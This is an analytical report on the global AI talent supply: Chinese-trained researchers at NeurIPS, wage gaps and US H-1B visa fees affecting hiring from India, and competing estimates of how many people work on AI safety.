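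Carnegie reports that America relies more on Chinese graduates than before, with their share of authors in the United States rising four points to about 36 per cent. But KrASIA cites a 2022 figure of 38 per cent from the Paulson Institute, MacroPolo's parent organisation, which would mean the share has fallen slightly. Carnegie also reports that the ratio of Chinese-trained researchers in America to American-trained ones in China fell from 46 to 1 in 2022 to 30 to 1 in 2025. The 2022 ratio rests on only about ten American-trained people in China. With 15, it would have been 31 to 1, almost the same as in 2025.

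A first degree is an imperfect guide to where someone comes from. Fei-Fei Li, a founder of the AI company World Labs, grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so the tracker would class her as American and, if she moved to Beijing, count her as an American going to China. Some of the 118 people counted as coming to China may therefore be Chinese citizens returning home. The small number suggests that China has had little success in recruiting foreigners, despite the new visa for scientists and the generous research grants described in The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

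The number of NeurIPS authors in the United States grew by at least half between 2022 and 2025, even though their share of all authors fell by 12 points. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, 2,671 in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025. MacroPolo's 2022 sample had 4.7 authors per paper, which implies at most 12,500 authors that year, some 5,800 of them in the United States. Applying the 2025 US share to all 25,677 authors that year gives about 8,800. Part of this growth may come from longer author lists, since the papers in The Economist's sample had more than six authors each. The counts also give junior co-authors the same weight as the person who had the idea.

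China's lead also depends on how selective the measure is. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites figures from the data firm Digital Science of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. Among NeurIPS authors the ratio is only 1.2 to 1. MacroPolo also counted the authors NeurIPS selected to give talks on their papers, roughly the top 2 per cent of the field, and in 2022 the United States was far ahead in that group.

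The NeurIPS studies count only people who publish, and many of the best-paid researchers no longer do. The Economist notes that American talent is increasingly concentrated in secretive frontier companies, while Chinese scientists often need conference papers for promotion and Chinese companies are more open about their models. The institutional ranking is consistent with American companies publishing less. Google, Microsoft and Meta were all in the top ten in 2022, but only Google of the three was there in 2025.

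China's lead is small enough that researchers who don't publish could reverse it. Across all 25,677 authors, the lead is about 1,650 people. If American companies employ over 1,650 more researchers of this standard who publish nothing than Chinese companies do, the United States is still ahead. OpenAI credited 483 people for GPT-5 alone, though these include marketing and design staff, and some of them surely publish. The shift towards China since 2022 is well supported, but it is much less certain that China now has more elite researchers than the United States.

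### Do Chinese researchers stay in the United States?

A rise in retention could mean that researchers are leaving America for China, or that fewer are going to America. In the first case, an American safety employer would lose current staff, and in the second it would see fewer applicants in the years to come.

Sheehan and Zhuang tested the first possibility by following a fixed group. MacroPolo's original sample from 2019 included 100 people with Chinese first degrees who studied or worked at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had moved elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 per cent, but even the lower figure rules out a mass departure. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that about 90 per cent of Chinese researchers who came to America for a doctorate have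 historically stayed.

The Economist's figures look less reassuring. Among Chinese authors with a graduate degree from abroad, 12 per cent had returned to China by 2019 and 28 per cent by 2025. The two results are compatible because they describe different people. The 87 per cent refers to researchers who were already established in America or studying there in 2019, whereas the 28 per cent includes more recent graduates and graduates of universities in Britain, Singapore and elsewhere. The 28 per cent also covers only people who still publish at NeurIPS. It probably overstates how many go home, because it leaves out Chinese graduates who join a company such as OpenAI and stop publishing but still counts those who become professors in Shanghai.

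The larger change is in how many researchers move to America. In 2019, 56 per cent of authors with first degrees from China were at American institutions and 37 per cent were at Chinese ones. By 2025 the figures were 21 and 69 per cent. Since most of those who had settled in America stayed, the change must come mainly from newer researchers who never moved there. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that surprised the company's rivals in January 2025, had a foreign degree. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that a study from Stanford and its Hoover Institution also found that China now produces frontier researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad.

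Ma and Yang attribute this to a booming job market in China and tighter American visa rules. Pay no longer gives America a clear advantage. Ma described pay at Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Researchers who had moved back told The Economist that good jobs and being near their families outweighed the long hours and fierce competition. Nobody has measured how much each reason contributes. Easing visa rules could bring the applicants back fairly quickly if visas are the main obstacle, but it would do much less if they prefer the jobs at home.

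### What this means for safety research

China also has AI safety researchers. In February 2025, a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The NeurIPS studies do not sort authors by subject, so they can't show how large this community is. The Carnegie Endowment describes the authors as working on model capabilities, efficiency, adaptation and compression, among other topics, and most of them probably do little work related to safety.

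China's share of safety research could differ from its 41 per cent share of authors. If one in 50 authors in China worked on safety and one in 20 in the United States (both invented figures), the sample would contain about 83 safety researchers in China and 176 in the United States, even though China has more authors overall.

Some AI safety work has to happen inside Chinese companies. Moonshot and several of its Chinese competitors publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so an evaluator in London can download and test the models without hiring anyone in China. But the developer decides what training data to use and whether to delay a release. A safety researcher on the developer's staff could improve those decisions, while adding more researchers in San Francisco would do little to improve them.

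Foreign safety employers can't easily recruit from the 41 per cent. They would have to persuade people to leave China, where pay and career prospects have improved, and then obtain visas for them. A non-profit that pays less than American companies has little to offer someone whose Chinese employer pays almost as much as those companies do. Since 15 September 2026, China has also restricted foreign travel for people who break its export controls, which may make some researchers more cautious about working abroad.

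Researchers with Chinese first degrees who already live in the United States are a more realistic source. Scaling up from the sample gives about 3,100 of them among the 2025 authors, and Sheehan and Zhuang's results suggest that most will stay. Companies, universities and non-profits can hire them on much the same terms as anyone else with the right to work there. Government bodies that require citizenship or a security clearance often can't, so it hurts them more when American-trained candidates go into industry.

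Many of these researchers are also senior enough to train others. Of the 87 who stayed in America, 40 are professors and 41 work for companies. Persuading one professor to work on safety may add more safety researchers in the long run than hiring one new graduate. The same is true in China, where five of the ten who left America became professors at leading universities.

British employers have a smaller local supply. In the sample, 312 authors, or 3 per cent, work in the United Kingdom, which would be about 780 across the whole conference if the same share holds. That includes students and people who do not want to leave Google DeepMind or their university. A British safety organisation that wants more than a few such researchers will have to recruit some of them abroad or train people who have not yet reached that level.

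## Wages in India and the United States, and how they shape hiring

India trains only 4 per cent of the researchers who publish at NeurIPS, but it has one of the world's largest pools of engineers, and they earn a fraction of American pay. An employer who can't find or afford staff in San Francisco could hire in Bengaluru, the centre of India's technology industry. How much this relieves a shortage depends on the kind of worker the employer needs.

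### Where the AI workforce lives

*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a study by the European think tank Interface, covers more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals in 84 countries. The data come from a September 2025 snapshot by Revelio Labs, which collects public professional profiles. Interface used a language model to sort the profiles into three tiers.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Country with the most |
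|---|---|---|
| 0 | People in non-technical jobs in the AI industry, or with an interest in AI but a job in another field | India |
| 1 | Software developers and data scientists, who may use simple machine learning | India |
| 2 | Researchers and engineers who work directly with deep learning, the methods behind modern AI | United States |

The United States has the largest AI workforce, narrowly ahead of India. Bengaluru alone has over 207,000 AI professionals, more than twice as many as any American city. San Francisco has the highest concentration in America, with 23.9 AI professionals per 1,000 inhabitants, of whom 3.3 are in Tier 2.

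Some of the Indian figures are hard to reconcile. Interface puts India's share of the global AI workforce at just over 16 per cent, or roughly 260,000 people. Its figures imply that about four in five of them work in Bengaluru, which is implausible given the size of the industry in Hyderabad, Delhi and Pune. Interface also ranks Bengaluru first per head, but the city would beat San Francisco only if its population were below 8.7 million, about what it was at the 2011 census. The Indian total is also low compared with Bain's forecast of 1.2 million AI workers in India by 2027. Interface's data are therefore better for comparing countries than for judging how many engineers an employer could hire.

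Germany now ranks fifth in the world, with more than 17,000 people in Tier 2, and is catching up with Britain. The Netherlands has the highest density of Tier 2 workers in the European Union, and Amsterdam has 2.5 per 1,000 inhabitants, close to Seattle's 2.8. These numbers are approximate, because the language model put only 80 of 100 test profiles in the right tier. Germany has more than four times as many people in Tier 1 as in Tier 2, so if the model wrongly placed one Tier 1 software professional in twenty in Tier 2, about 4,000 of the 17,000 would be errors.

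Revelio Labs collects profiles from websites that few people in China use, so its data leave out China's domestic workforce. Interface cites other research that puts the technology workforce of cities such as Beijing and Shanghai at more than 500,000. The United States and India therefore lead every other country in the data, but the data can't show whether they lead China.

### An eleven-fold difference in pay

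Interface compares a median salary of $12,000 for software professionals in India with $131,450 in the United States. It attributes the Indian figure to the state government of Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru. Karnataka has a reason to advertise low wages because it wants foreign companies to open offices there. The American figure matches the Bureau of Labor Statistics' median for software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers in May 2024.

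Neither figure is specific to AI, and the two may not describe similar workers. Each median covers both new graduates and people with 20 years' experience. If Indian firms employ a larger share of recent graduates, which is likely in a fast-growing industry, the gap between equally experienced engineers is smaller than eleven to one.

Employers care about the cost of getting the work done. If office space, management, travel and other overheads double the cost of the Indian engineer to $24,000 a year, hiring in India costs less for the same work as long as the Indian engineer produces more than about 18 per cent (24,000/131,450) of what the American one does. This comparison leaves out the American engineer's overheads, which biases it against India.

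Few companies save this much, because the engineers they want earn more than the median. The next table varies the salary but keeps the assumption that overheads double the cost.

| Indian salary | Cost with overheads | Output needed, compared with an American on $131,450 |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $24,000 | 18% |
| $30,000 | $60,000 | 46% |
| $50,000 | $100,000 | 76% |
| $65,725 | $131,450 | 100% |

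An equally productive engineer is thus worth hiring in India at any salary up to about five and a half times the Indian median. The first row of the table implies a saving of 82 per cent for equal work. Native Teams and Robert Walters claim savings of only 40 to 68 per cent for British companies that hire abroad. Part of the difference arises because British pay is lower than American pay, but the lower rows of the table are probably closer to what companies experience.

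Supervision can cost more than the salary. If the Indian engineer on $12,000 takes up a tenth of an American engineer's time, the yearly cost rises by about $13,000 and the required output rises from 18 to 28 per cent. If the supervisor is instead a researcher on $500,000, a tenth of their time costs $50,000 and the required output rises to 56 per cent.

### Why research skill costs much the same everywhere

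The calculation works best for routine engineering, such as maintaining a website, cleaning data or writing tests for existing software. A manager can describe the task in advance and check the result, and two engineers who each do half as much can replace one. Many thousands of people in India can do this work, so an employer only has to match what other local employers pay.

The 18 per cent threshold means little for research jobs, because research output doesn't add up in the same way. Five people who each have a fifth of a leading researcher's skill won't necessarily find the idea that the leading researcher would have found, and someone has to read and correct the work of all five.

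Leading researchers also have offers from abroad. A researcher in Bengaluru who could earn $500,000 in San Francisco might give up $100,000 of it to stay near family (both figures are invented). A local employer would then have to pay about $400,000, or 33 times the Indian median. With $12,000 in overheads, the employer breaks even if the researcher is 82 per cent as productive there as in San Francisco, and could make a modest saving if distance does little harm to the work. Damien Ma's remark that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI pay about as much as Silicon Valley suggests that worldwide bidding has already pushed pay in China towards American levels.

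This bidding depends on the researcher being free to leave. If the United States refused the visa and the next-best offer was $200,000 in Singapore, a Bengaluru employer could pay much less than $400,000. Stricter American visa rules therefore tend to lower the pay of the most skilled people in India and make it more attractive to employ them there.

India's training programmes will mostly add engineers. A state-backed academy in Hyderabad aims to train 250,000 AI engineers, while the national IndiaAI Mission, launched in 2024, includes support for 500 doctoral candidates. Even if all 500 candidates finished, they would do little to relieve a worldwide shortage of experienced researchers.

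### Four ways to hire across the gap

Large companies often open their own offices in India. Bengaluru has more than 880 "global capability centres", where foreign companies employ Indian staff directly instead of paying a contractor. The company keeps control of its code and can promote good engineers, but it has to fill enough jobs to justify an office and local managers, which an organisation with 20 employees can't do if it is hiring only two engineers.

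Small employers can hire remotely by contracting with a freelancer or by using a payroll firm that acts as the legal employer in the worker's country. This takes little set-up, but the manager and the engineer may share only a few working hours a day. San Francisco is twelve and a half hours behind Bengaluru in summer and thirteen and a half in winter, so one of them has to work early or late for them to talk.

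In either arrangement, the employer has to decide whether pay should depend on where people live. A company that pays $200,000 in San Francisco might offer 40 per cent of that, or $80,000, in Bengaluru. This is more than six times the local median, so the company can choose among the best local engineers and still save $120,000 on each. Indian universities and start-ups then have to compete with that salary, even though nobody has emigrated. An employer who pays the same everywhere can attract still better candidates, but gives up the saving.

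Workers can also move to where pay is higher. People who took their first degree in India made up 19.0 per cent of the American AI workforce in September 2025, up from 15.6 per cent in April 2024, according to Interface. Migration does the most to relieve a local shortage in America, because the new hire can work beside senior colleagues. It is also the channel that governments control most.

### The $100,000 visa fee

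To hire a foreign graduate for a skilled job, American employers usually apply for an H-1B visa, and the law limits most new H-1B visas to 85,000 a year. In September 2025, President Trump announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which he said would protect Americans from losing their jobs to lower-paid foreigners, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about Trump's US$100,000 H-1B visa fee* (2026). Interface says the fee also covers extensions of existing visas, but the immigration law firm Fragomen (2026) says it covers only petitions for workers who must collect their visa at an American consulate, which in practice means people living abroad.

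Court rulings had stopped the government from collecting the $100,000 H-1B visa fee by early October 2026. A federal court in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025, but on 8 June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck it down in a case brought by 20 states. He held that it was a tax Congress had never authorised, and his ruling applies nationwide, according to Fragomen. He briefly suspended his order so the government could appeal. On 24 July, the appeals court declined to keep the fee in effect during the appeal, Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. Four days later, the immigration service agreed to stop collecting it, according to AILA's *Federal Court Cases* (2026), a bulletin for immigration lawyers.

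The $100,000 H-1B fee could still return. Trump extended it in September 2026 to 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). A federal judge in California has also thrown out the policies that implement it because the agencies broke the rules for making regulations, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*. The law firm Fredrikson doesn't expect a final decision from the Massachusetts appeal until 2027, and the losing side may appeal to the Supreme Court.

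The government has also proposed a second fee, which has a different legal basis and would apply to different employers than the first. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition under the annual cap. If the department adopts the rule, it will apply to petitions filed in 2027, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026).

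| Who is hiring whom | $100,000 fee of September 2025 | $103,265 fee proposed in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A company hires an engineer living in India | Pays | Pays |
| A company hires a foreign graduate already in the United States | Usually exempt | Pays |
| A university or non-profit research organisation hires from abroad | Pays | Exempt |
| An employer extends a worker's existing visa | Usually exempt | Exempt |

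The second row shows the most important difference for AI employers. The new fee would apply to companies hiring foreigners with advanced degrees from American universities, according to McKenzie (2026), a science policy reporter. Under the first fee, a company could hire these graduates without paying, as long as they were already in the country. According to Interface, non-residents make up 67 per cent of new American master's graduates in AI-related software subjects. The government is also considering a $100,000 fee on the permits that let foreign students work after graduation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026).

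The American company in the earlier example could instead bring the engineer over from India on an H-1B visa. The visa initially lasts up to three years, so a $100,000 fee adds about $33,000 a year and raises the yearly cost from $131,450 to about $165,000. The output at which it pays to employ a median-wage engineer in India then falls from 18 to 15 per cent. This would change few decisions, because India was already much cheaper. For an experienced engineer who earns $50,000 in India, the threshold falls from 76 to 61 per cent, which could change the decision. If that engineer leaves after one year, the company bears the whole fee in that year and the threshold falls to 43 per cent.

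A flat fee raises hiring costs proportionally more for employers who pay lower salaries. Spread over three years, it equals 25 per cent of the median American software salary but only 3 per cent of the pay of a researcher on $1 million, so a frontier AI company that badly wants someone will pay it.

### How employers and other governments responded

H-1B visa registrations by large outsourcing firms, which place many engineers on ordinary salaries, reportedly fell by 92 per cent (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year*, 2026). The newsletter Migrant Insider reports that only 85 employers had paid the $100,000 visa fee by the time of the June ruling against it (*Federal Judge Kills Trump's $100,000 H-1B Fee*). The law firm Littler (2026) calls the fee a significant deterrent to sponsoring foreign workers. NPZ Law Group reports that some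 firms have hurried to file petitions without paying since the courts blocked the fee (*The $100,000 H-1B Fee Is Blocked Again*, 2026).

These reports suggest that employers respond to the fee, but not that the United States lost most of the workers concerned. A company could avoid the fee by hiring a foreign graduate already living in the country. The outsourcing firms may have moved the work to India, hired Americans or turned down contracts, and the number of registrations doesn't show which they did.

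The government seems to expect a much weaker response to its new proposal. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026) reports an official estimate that the $103,265 fee would raise $8.8 billion a year. That is almost exactly the fee multiplied by 85,000, so the estimate depends on employers using every available visa. They might, since applications have exceeded the cap for years, but the visas would then go to employers who can afford the fee for each hire.

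Other countries are trying to attract the same people. In January 2026, the European Union and India concluded a trade agreement with an accompanying migration framework, which will open legal routes for Indian professionals in 17 kinds of services, including IT and research. Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland offer incentives such as tax breaks and language training. The number of Indian students in Germany has grown by nearly 20 per cent, while arrivals of Indian students in the United States fell by 46 per cent in a year.

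Interface also found that, for the first time in its data, more AI workers are moving from the United States to Europe than in the opposite direction. The $100,000 fee can't have caused this, because the data end in the month Trump announced it. Incentives don't guarantee that workers will come. France relaxed a tax on employers who hire from outside the European Union, but it issued 15.9 per cent fewer visas to salaried workers in 2025.

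### Where safety employers want people to work

Safety employers mostly hire in expensive places. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute have theirs in London. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, people who work on American policy will probably have to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there, and those who work on European policy will probably have to live in Brussels.

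Training programmes often require people to move as well. Zurek spent six months in the San Francisco Bay Area on the Astra Fellowship, and can't imagine how else an outsider could have learned "fieldbuilding". This is work that helps the safety field grow, such as running training programmes or advising donors.

Citizenship and clearance rules close some government posts to foreigners. An engineer in Bengaluru can't take such a post at any salary, and neither can an Indian citizen already working in San Francisco on an H-1B visa. According to a figure cited by Interface, 67 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions are foreign-born. Some have become American citizens, but a citizenship requirement still excludes a large share of these researchers. Zurek adds that some government posts also require a law or policy degree, which rules out many engineers who are citizens.

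Visa fees would affect safety organisations unevenly. A $100,000 fee would add 22 per cent to what a non-profit spends over three years on a hire paid $150,000 a year. The proposed $103,265 fee exempts non-profit research organisations, but the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) warns that not every non-profit qualifies. A laboratory that publishes safety research has a good case for exemption, while a group that lobbies, makes grants or runs courses may have to pay, even though it hires for the same purpose.

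### Do safety jobs have to be done in person?

People who can't move complain that these arrangements shut them out. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes how Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, spent six months taking advice, attending events and working unpaid for two safety organisations without yet winning a paid contract. In the comments below it, she asked for opportunities that don't require people to relocate for months. Another commenter, Karen Maria Alston, wondered whether the field selects people who can afford a long period of uncertainty instead of those who could contribute most.

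Hiring through personal contacts makes distance a greater obstacle. Zurek thinks such contacts are a generalist's most promising route into safety work. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, wrote below Marais's account that referrals from people he knows well are a good way to find skilled candidates, but keep him from hiring outside his circle. Someone in Nairobi or Bengaluru has fewer chances to meet the people who make such referrals. These accounts come from a handful of people, though, and Marais had the same difficulty despite attending a conference in London.

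Employers have good reasons to want some staff nearby. A lobbyist needs to meet legislators, and a company may not want an outsider to download an unreleased model onto a laptop abroad. Newcomers also need experienced colleagues nearby to catch mistakes before they waste a month of work. Zurek suspects that fellows from short or remote programmes are less likely to stay in the field, but she has no figures on this.

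Supervision is the strongest of these reasons, because it undermines the usual argument for hiring where wages are low. Suppose a junior researcher costs $150,000 in San Francisco and $40,000 in India, and a non-profit values a year of the San Francisco researcher's work at $400,000. If the non-profit could supervise any number of people, the Indian researcher would be the better buy at 27 per cent of the American's output. If its senior researcher can guide only four juniors, each place must produce as much as possible after costs. A place filled in San Francisco yields $250,000. The researcher in India would have to produce $290,000 worth of work to match it, or 73 per cent of the American's output. (All these figures are invented.)

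The argument for working in person is much weaker for people who need little guidance. Safety employers say they value independence above almost everything else, and independent researchers are the easiest to employ remotely. They may cost nearly as much in Bengaluru as in London, because AI companies want to hire them too. But remote work would still let safety organisations hire people who can't get a visa or don't want to move their families.

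Safety organisations could save more from lower wages in India on software engineering, accounting and web design than on research. A non-profit that employs 20 people at $150,000 each could hire four of its engineers in India at $60,000 each, including overheads, and save $360,000 a year. That would pay for two more researchers, if it could find them.

Some groups instead supervise new researchers locally, without anyone having to emigrate. The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers in AI governance and safety, AI Safety South Africa runs courses in Cape Town, and the Indian government announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025, which draws on universities and research institutes around the country. Their staff can guide newcomers in person, and a budget of $1 million pays for 20 people at $50,000 instead of six at $150,000. They also know their own governments better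 than a researcher in San Francisco would. However, they have to compete for experienced staff with foreign companies that hire in the same cities. A safety group in Bengaluru that pays $30,000 offers two and a half times the median software salary, but an engineer good enough to lead its research could probably earn far more at one of the 880 company centres nearby.

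## Two counts of the AI safety workforce

The value of recruiting abroad or training newcomers depends partly on how many people already work on AI safety, since a hundred extra researchers would enlarge a field of 1,000 people by 10% but a field of 10,000 by only 1%. The most detailed public estimate is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which covers organisations around the world. In March 2026, the Bloomberg Opinion columnist Parmy Olson compared the number of safety staff at just four frontier AI companies with their whole workforce. For the companies both covered, Olson's total for safety staff is more than three times McAleese's.

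### McAleese's list of organisations

McAleese listed organisations that work on AI safety, which he found through web searches, Google's Gemini Deep Research tool and data from MATS. He then estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each one devotes to safety, counting two half-time staff as one FTE. For each estimate, he looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". He used each organisation's founding year to work out how many FTEs the field had in every year since 2010, and fitted a growth curve to the totals.

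He estimated 604 FTEs in technical safety research and about 500 in non-technical work, compared with 300 and 100 in a similar count he made in 2022. The technical FTEs are at 67 active organisations. The next table sorts them by type of employer, using the entries in his list.

| Employer | Technical FTEs | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profits, start-ups and other independent groups | 332 | METR 31, Apart Research 30, Goodfire 29 |
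| Universities | 131 | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger's group 15 |
| AI companies | 90 | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 |
| Government bodies | 51 | UK AI Security Institute 50 |

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 122 of the 604. Evaluation accounts for 100, all at three organisations, and work on the safety of language models accounts for 82. The largest category, miscellaneous, has 190 and includes research on jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). These totals are rough because McAleese gives each organisation a single label. For example, all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company also does other safety research.

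The non-technical list covers governance research, advocacy and regulation. Its largest entries are the European AI Office with 50 FTEs, the Centre for the Governance of AI with 40, and the UK AI Security Institute and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 each.

In the comments, people who knew some of the organisations corrected the guesses. One put the technical staff of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, at 18 instead of 10, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people instead of 30. A member of the Leverhulme Centre said its count of 25 was too high, because the centre works on a broad range of ethics and humanities topics and perhaps a quarter of the people listed deal with the risks McAleese has in mind.

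### How fast the safety workforce is growing

Technical FTEs doubled in the three years between McAleese's two counts, growing by about 26 per cent a year. But the curve he fitted grows by only 21 per cent a year, because it is based on the 2025 list alone.

McAleese estimated the earlier years by assuming that every organisation has had its present number of safety staff since it opened. This makes the early totals too high and the growth too slow. For example, Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded, when it can have had few employees. If an organisation grew from 10 safety staff to 40 between 2022 and 2025, those 30 extra people are included in the difference between the two counts, but the curve shows no growth for that organisation. One commenter who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people worked on extreme risks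 from AI at the time, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high.

| Method | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the 2022 count with the 2025 count | 26% a year | 71% a year |
| Use the 2025 list alone, for 2022 to 2025 | 16% a year | 18% a year |
| McAleese's fitted models, for 2010 to 2025 | 21% a year | about 30% a year |

The fitted technical rate is higher than 16 per cent because it includes 2020 to 2022, when the total on the 2025 list rose from 154 to 386. Anthropic, Redwood Research and many smaller groups started in that period. The 30 per cent rate for non-technical work must be an average, because McAleese fitted a straight line to those data and a straight line's percentage growth falls every year.

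The two counts are hard to compare. Non-technical organisations that already existed in 2022 have 294 FTEs on the 2025 list, almost three times as many as McAleese found in the entire non-technical field in 2022. Some of them have grown, but he must also have missed many people in 2022, so growth of 71 per cent a year is not credible. Technical growth, by contrast, is understated, because the 2022 total included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees outside the listed organisations, and the 2025 list includes hardly any. Excluding those 80 from the 2022 total gives technical growth of 40 per cent a year. The true rate is probably between 16 and 40 per cent.

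AI development may be growing faster than even the middle of that range. Another commenter estimated that research on AI capabilities is growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. If capabilities staff grew by 35 per cent a year and safety staff by 26 per cent, the ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff would halve in ten years. If safety staff grew by 21 per cent, it would halve in a little over six years.

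### Olson's count of four companies

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, argues that AI companies invest very little in safety staff compared with what they spend on making their systems more powerful. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. She calls her figure "a rough estimate". It amounts to 3.4 per cent of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

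Mentat is a second-hand source. It notes that Olson does not disclose her counting method or define "safety role", and that the number of people varies widely around the average, from two or three at xAI to roughly 200 at OpenAI.

The OpenAI figure has better support than the rest. Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, gave the same number in court during Elon Musk's legal dispute with the company, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). His count includes the teams that build guardrails and run evaluations, prepare for severe risks, train models to follow human values, write the rules for how models should behave, and carry out investigations. McAleese counts 25 people at OpenAI, 15 of them technical.

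### Why the counts disagree

Most of the difference between 25 and 200 comes from how each count defines safety work. McAleese says he included teams working full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability, and he judged their size partly from the research they publish. An engineer who builds the filter that stops ChatGPT from explaining how to make a nerve agent may publish nothing but belongs to one of Kolter's teams, as does someone who drafts the policy on medical advice. Both reduce harm from today's models, but neither is likely to discover how to tell whether a more capable model is hiding its goals. Kolter's figure is therefore more useful for judging how carefully OpenAI runs its products, and McAleese's for judging how many people work on unsolved research problems.

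Staff who divide their time between safety and other work are hard to count under either definition. McAleese acknowledges that many people at the companies may work on safety occasionally and that his method misses them. If, hypothetically, 1,000 engineers spent 5 per cent of their time on safety, they would add 50 FTEs, more than he lists for any single company.

Still, the companies make up too little of the field to change the total much. McAleese counts 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including governance staff. Replacing them with Olson's 373 would raise his total from about 1,090 to 1,360, or by a quarter.

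Including university researchers could change the count more. The commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had really counted people at AI safety organisations, and that many academics do safety research without calling it that. McAleese had suspected this too. He told Vaipan, an Effective Altruism Forum user who had asked him a question, that safety work had probably grown faster in universities than in new organisations, so the true number "could be much higher".

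*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) collected 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors, and used keywords to class 45 per cent of the papers as purely about safety. If the authors divide in the same way, about 9,200 of them wrote only on safety. Many probably contributed to only one paper, and some will have left the field since. If they spent a tenth of their time on safety on average, they would amount to 920 FTEs, one and a half times McAleese's technical total; at 2 per cent, they would amount to 184. Estimates of the safety workforce therefore depend heavily on how much of their time academics spend on safety, which nobody has measured.

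The technical list probably undercounts China too. Its only Chinese group is Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs out of 604, and a commenter named a Beijing safety institute that McAleese had missed. Chinese institutions employ 41 per cent of the NeurIPS authors in the Carnegie study, so even if very few of those authors work on safety, they probably amount to more than 10 FTEs.

Security specialists are missing from McAleese's list for a different reason. Information security was the most common skill in the AI company jobs that 80,000 Hours advertised, but the list has only 21 FTEs in AI security, all at small specialist organisations. Someone who protects Anthropic's model weights from theft reduces a serious risk, but is counted only if McAleese can infer their existence from Anthropic's research output.

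### Higher estimates

One commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions had all gone upwards. His estimate of technical researchers in 2016, for example, rose from fewer than 50 to more than 100. The commenter reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering people who have worked in the field for years, his present total is probably 50 to 100 per cent too low, and the true figure would be 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also stopped assuming that each one grew steadily from its founding, and now assumes it was fully staffed from the start. Part of the upward revision therefore comes from this changed assumption and is not evidence that people were missed.

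In January 2023, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 full-time-equivalent workers were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a 90 per cent interval from 200 to 1,000. The analysis, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, excluded wider safety and ethics work. If McAleese's total of 1,100 has the same relative uncertainty, its 90 per cent interval would be 550 to 2,750.

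Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a higher estimate in a reply to a reader of his newsletter. He was "pretty confident" that thousands of people work on misalignment, though not tens of thousands. He based this on his knowledge of the organisations, and added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a professional forecaster but had not published them. Most of the known problems with McAleese's list are omissions, so the true total is more likely to be above 1,100 than below it, and could well be 2,000 or more if part-time academic work counts.

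### Does a small share mean a shortage?

CSET estimates that the United States has 519,000 AI development workers, about 860 times McAleese's worldwide total of technical safety staff. A worldwide count of AI development workers would make the safety share smaller still. CSET's figure includes people who adapt and deploy AI at ordinary companies and have no part in training frontier models, and it probably includes some safety researchers too. The safety share is much larger at frontier companies alone, where Olson puts it at 3.4 per cent. Her figure would be higher if it excluded the companies' sales staff, lawyers and recruiters. If, hypothetically, only half of the 11,000 employees do technical work, the 373 safety staff would equal 6.8 per cent of that half.

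A ratio is also little help in estimating how many safety researchers the world needs. A commenter under McAleese's post called his totals "puny" compared with the hundreds of thousands of green jobs in Britain. Others answered that most green jobs are not research, and that the Human Genome Project involved about 3,000 researchers and the ITER fusion experiment about 2,000 (rough figures from ChatGPT). Large scientific projects are a closer comparison, but they had an agreed plan from early on, while safety researchers still disagree about which approaches could work.

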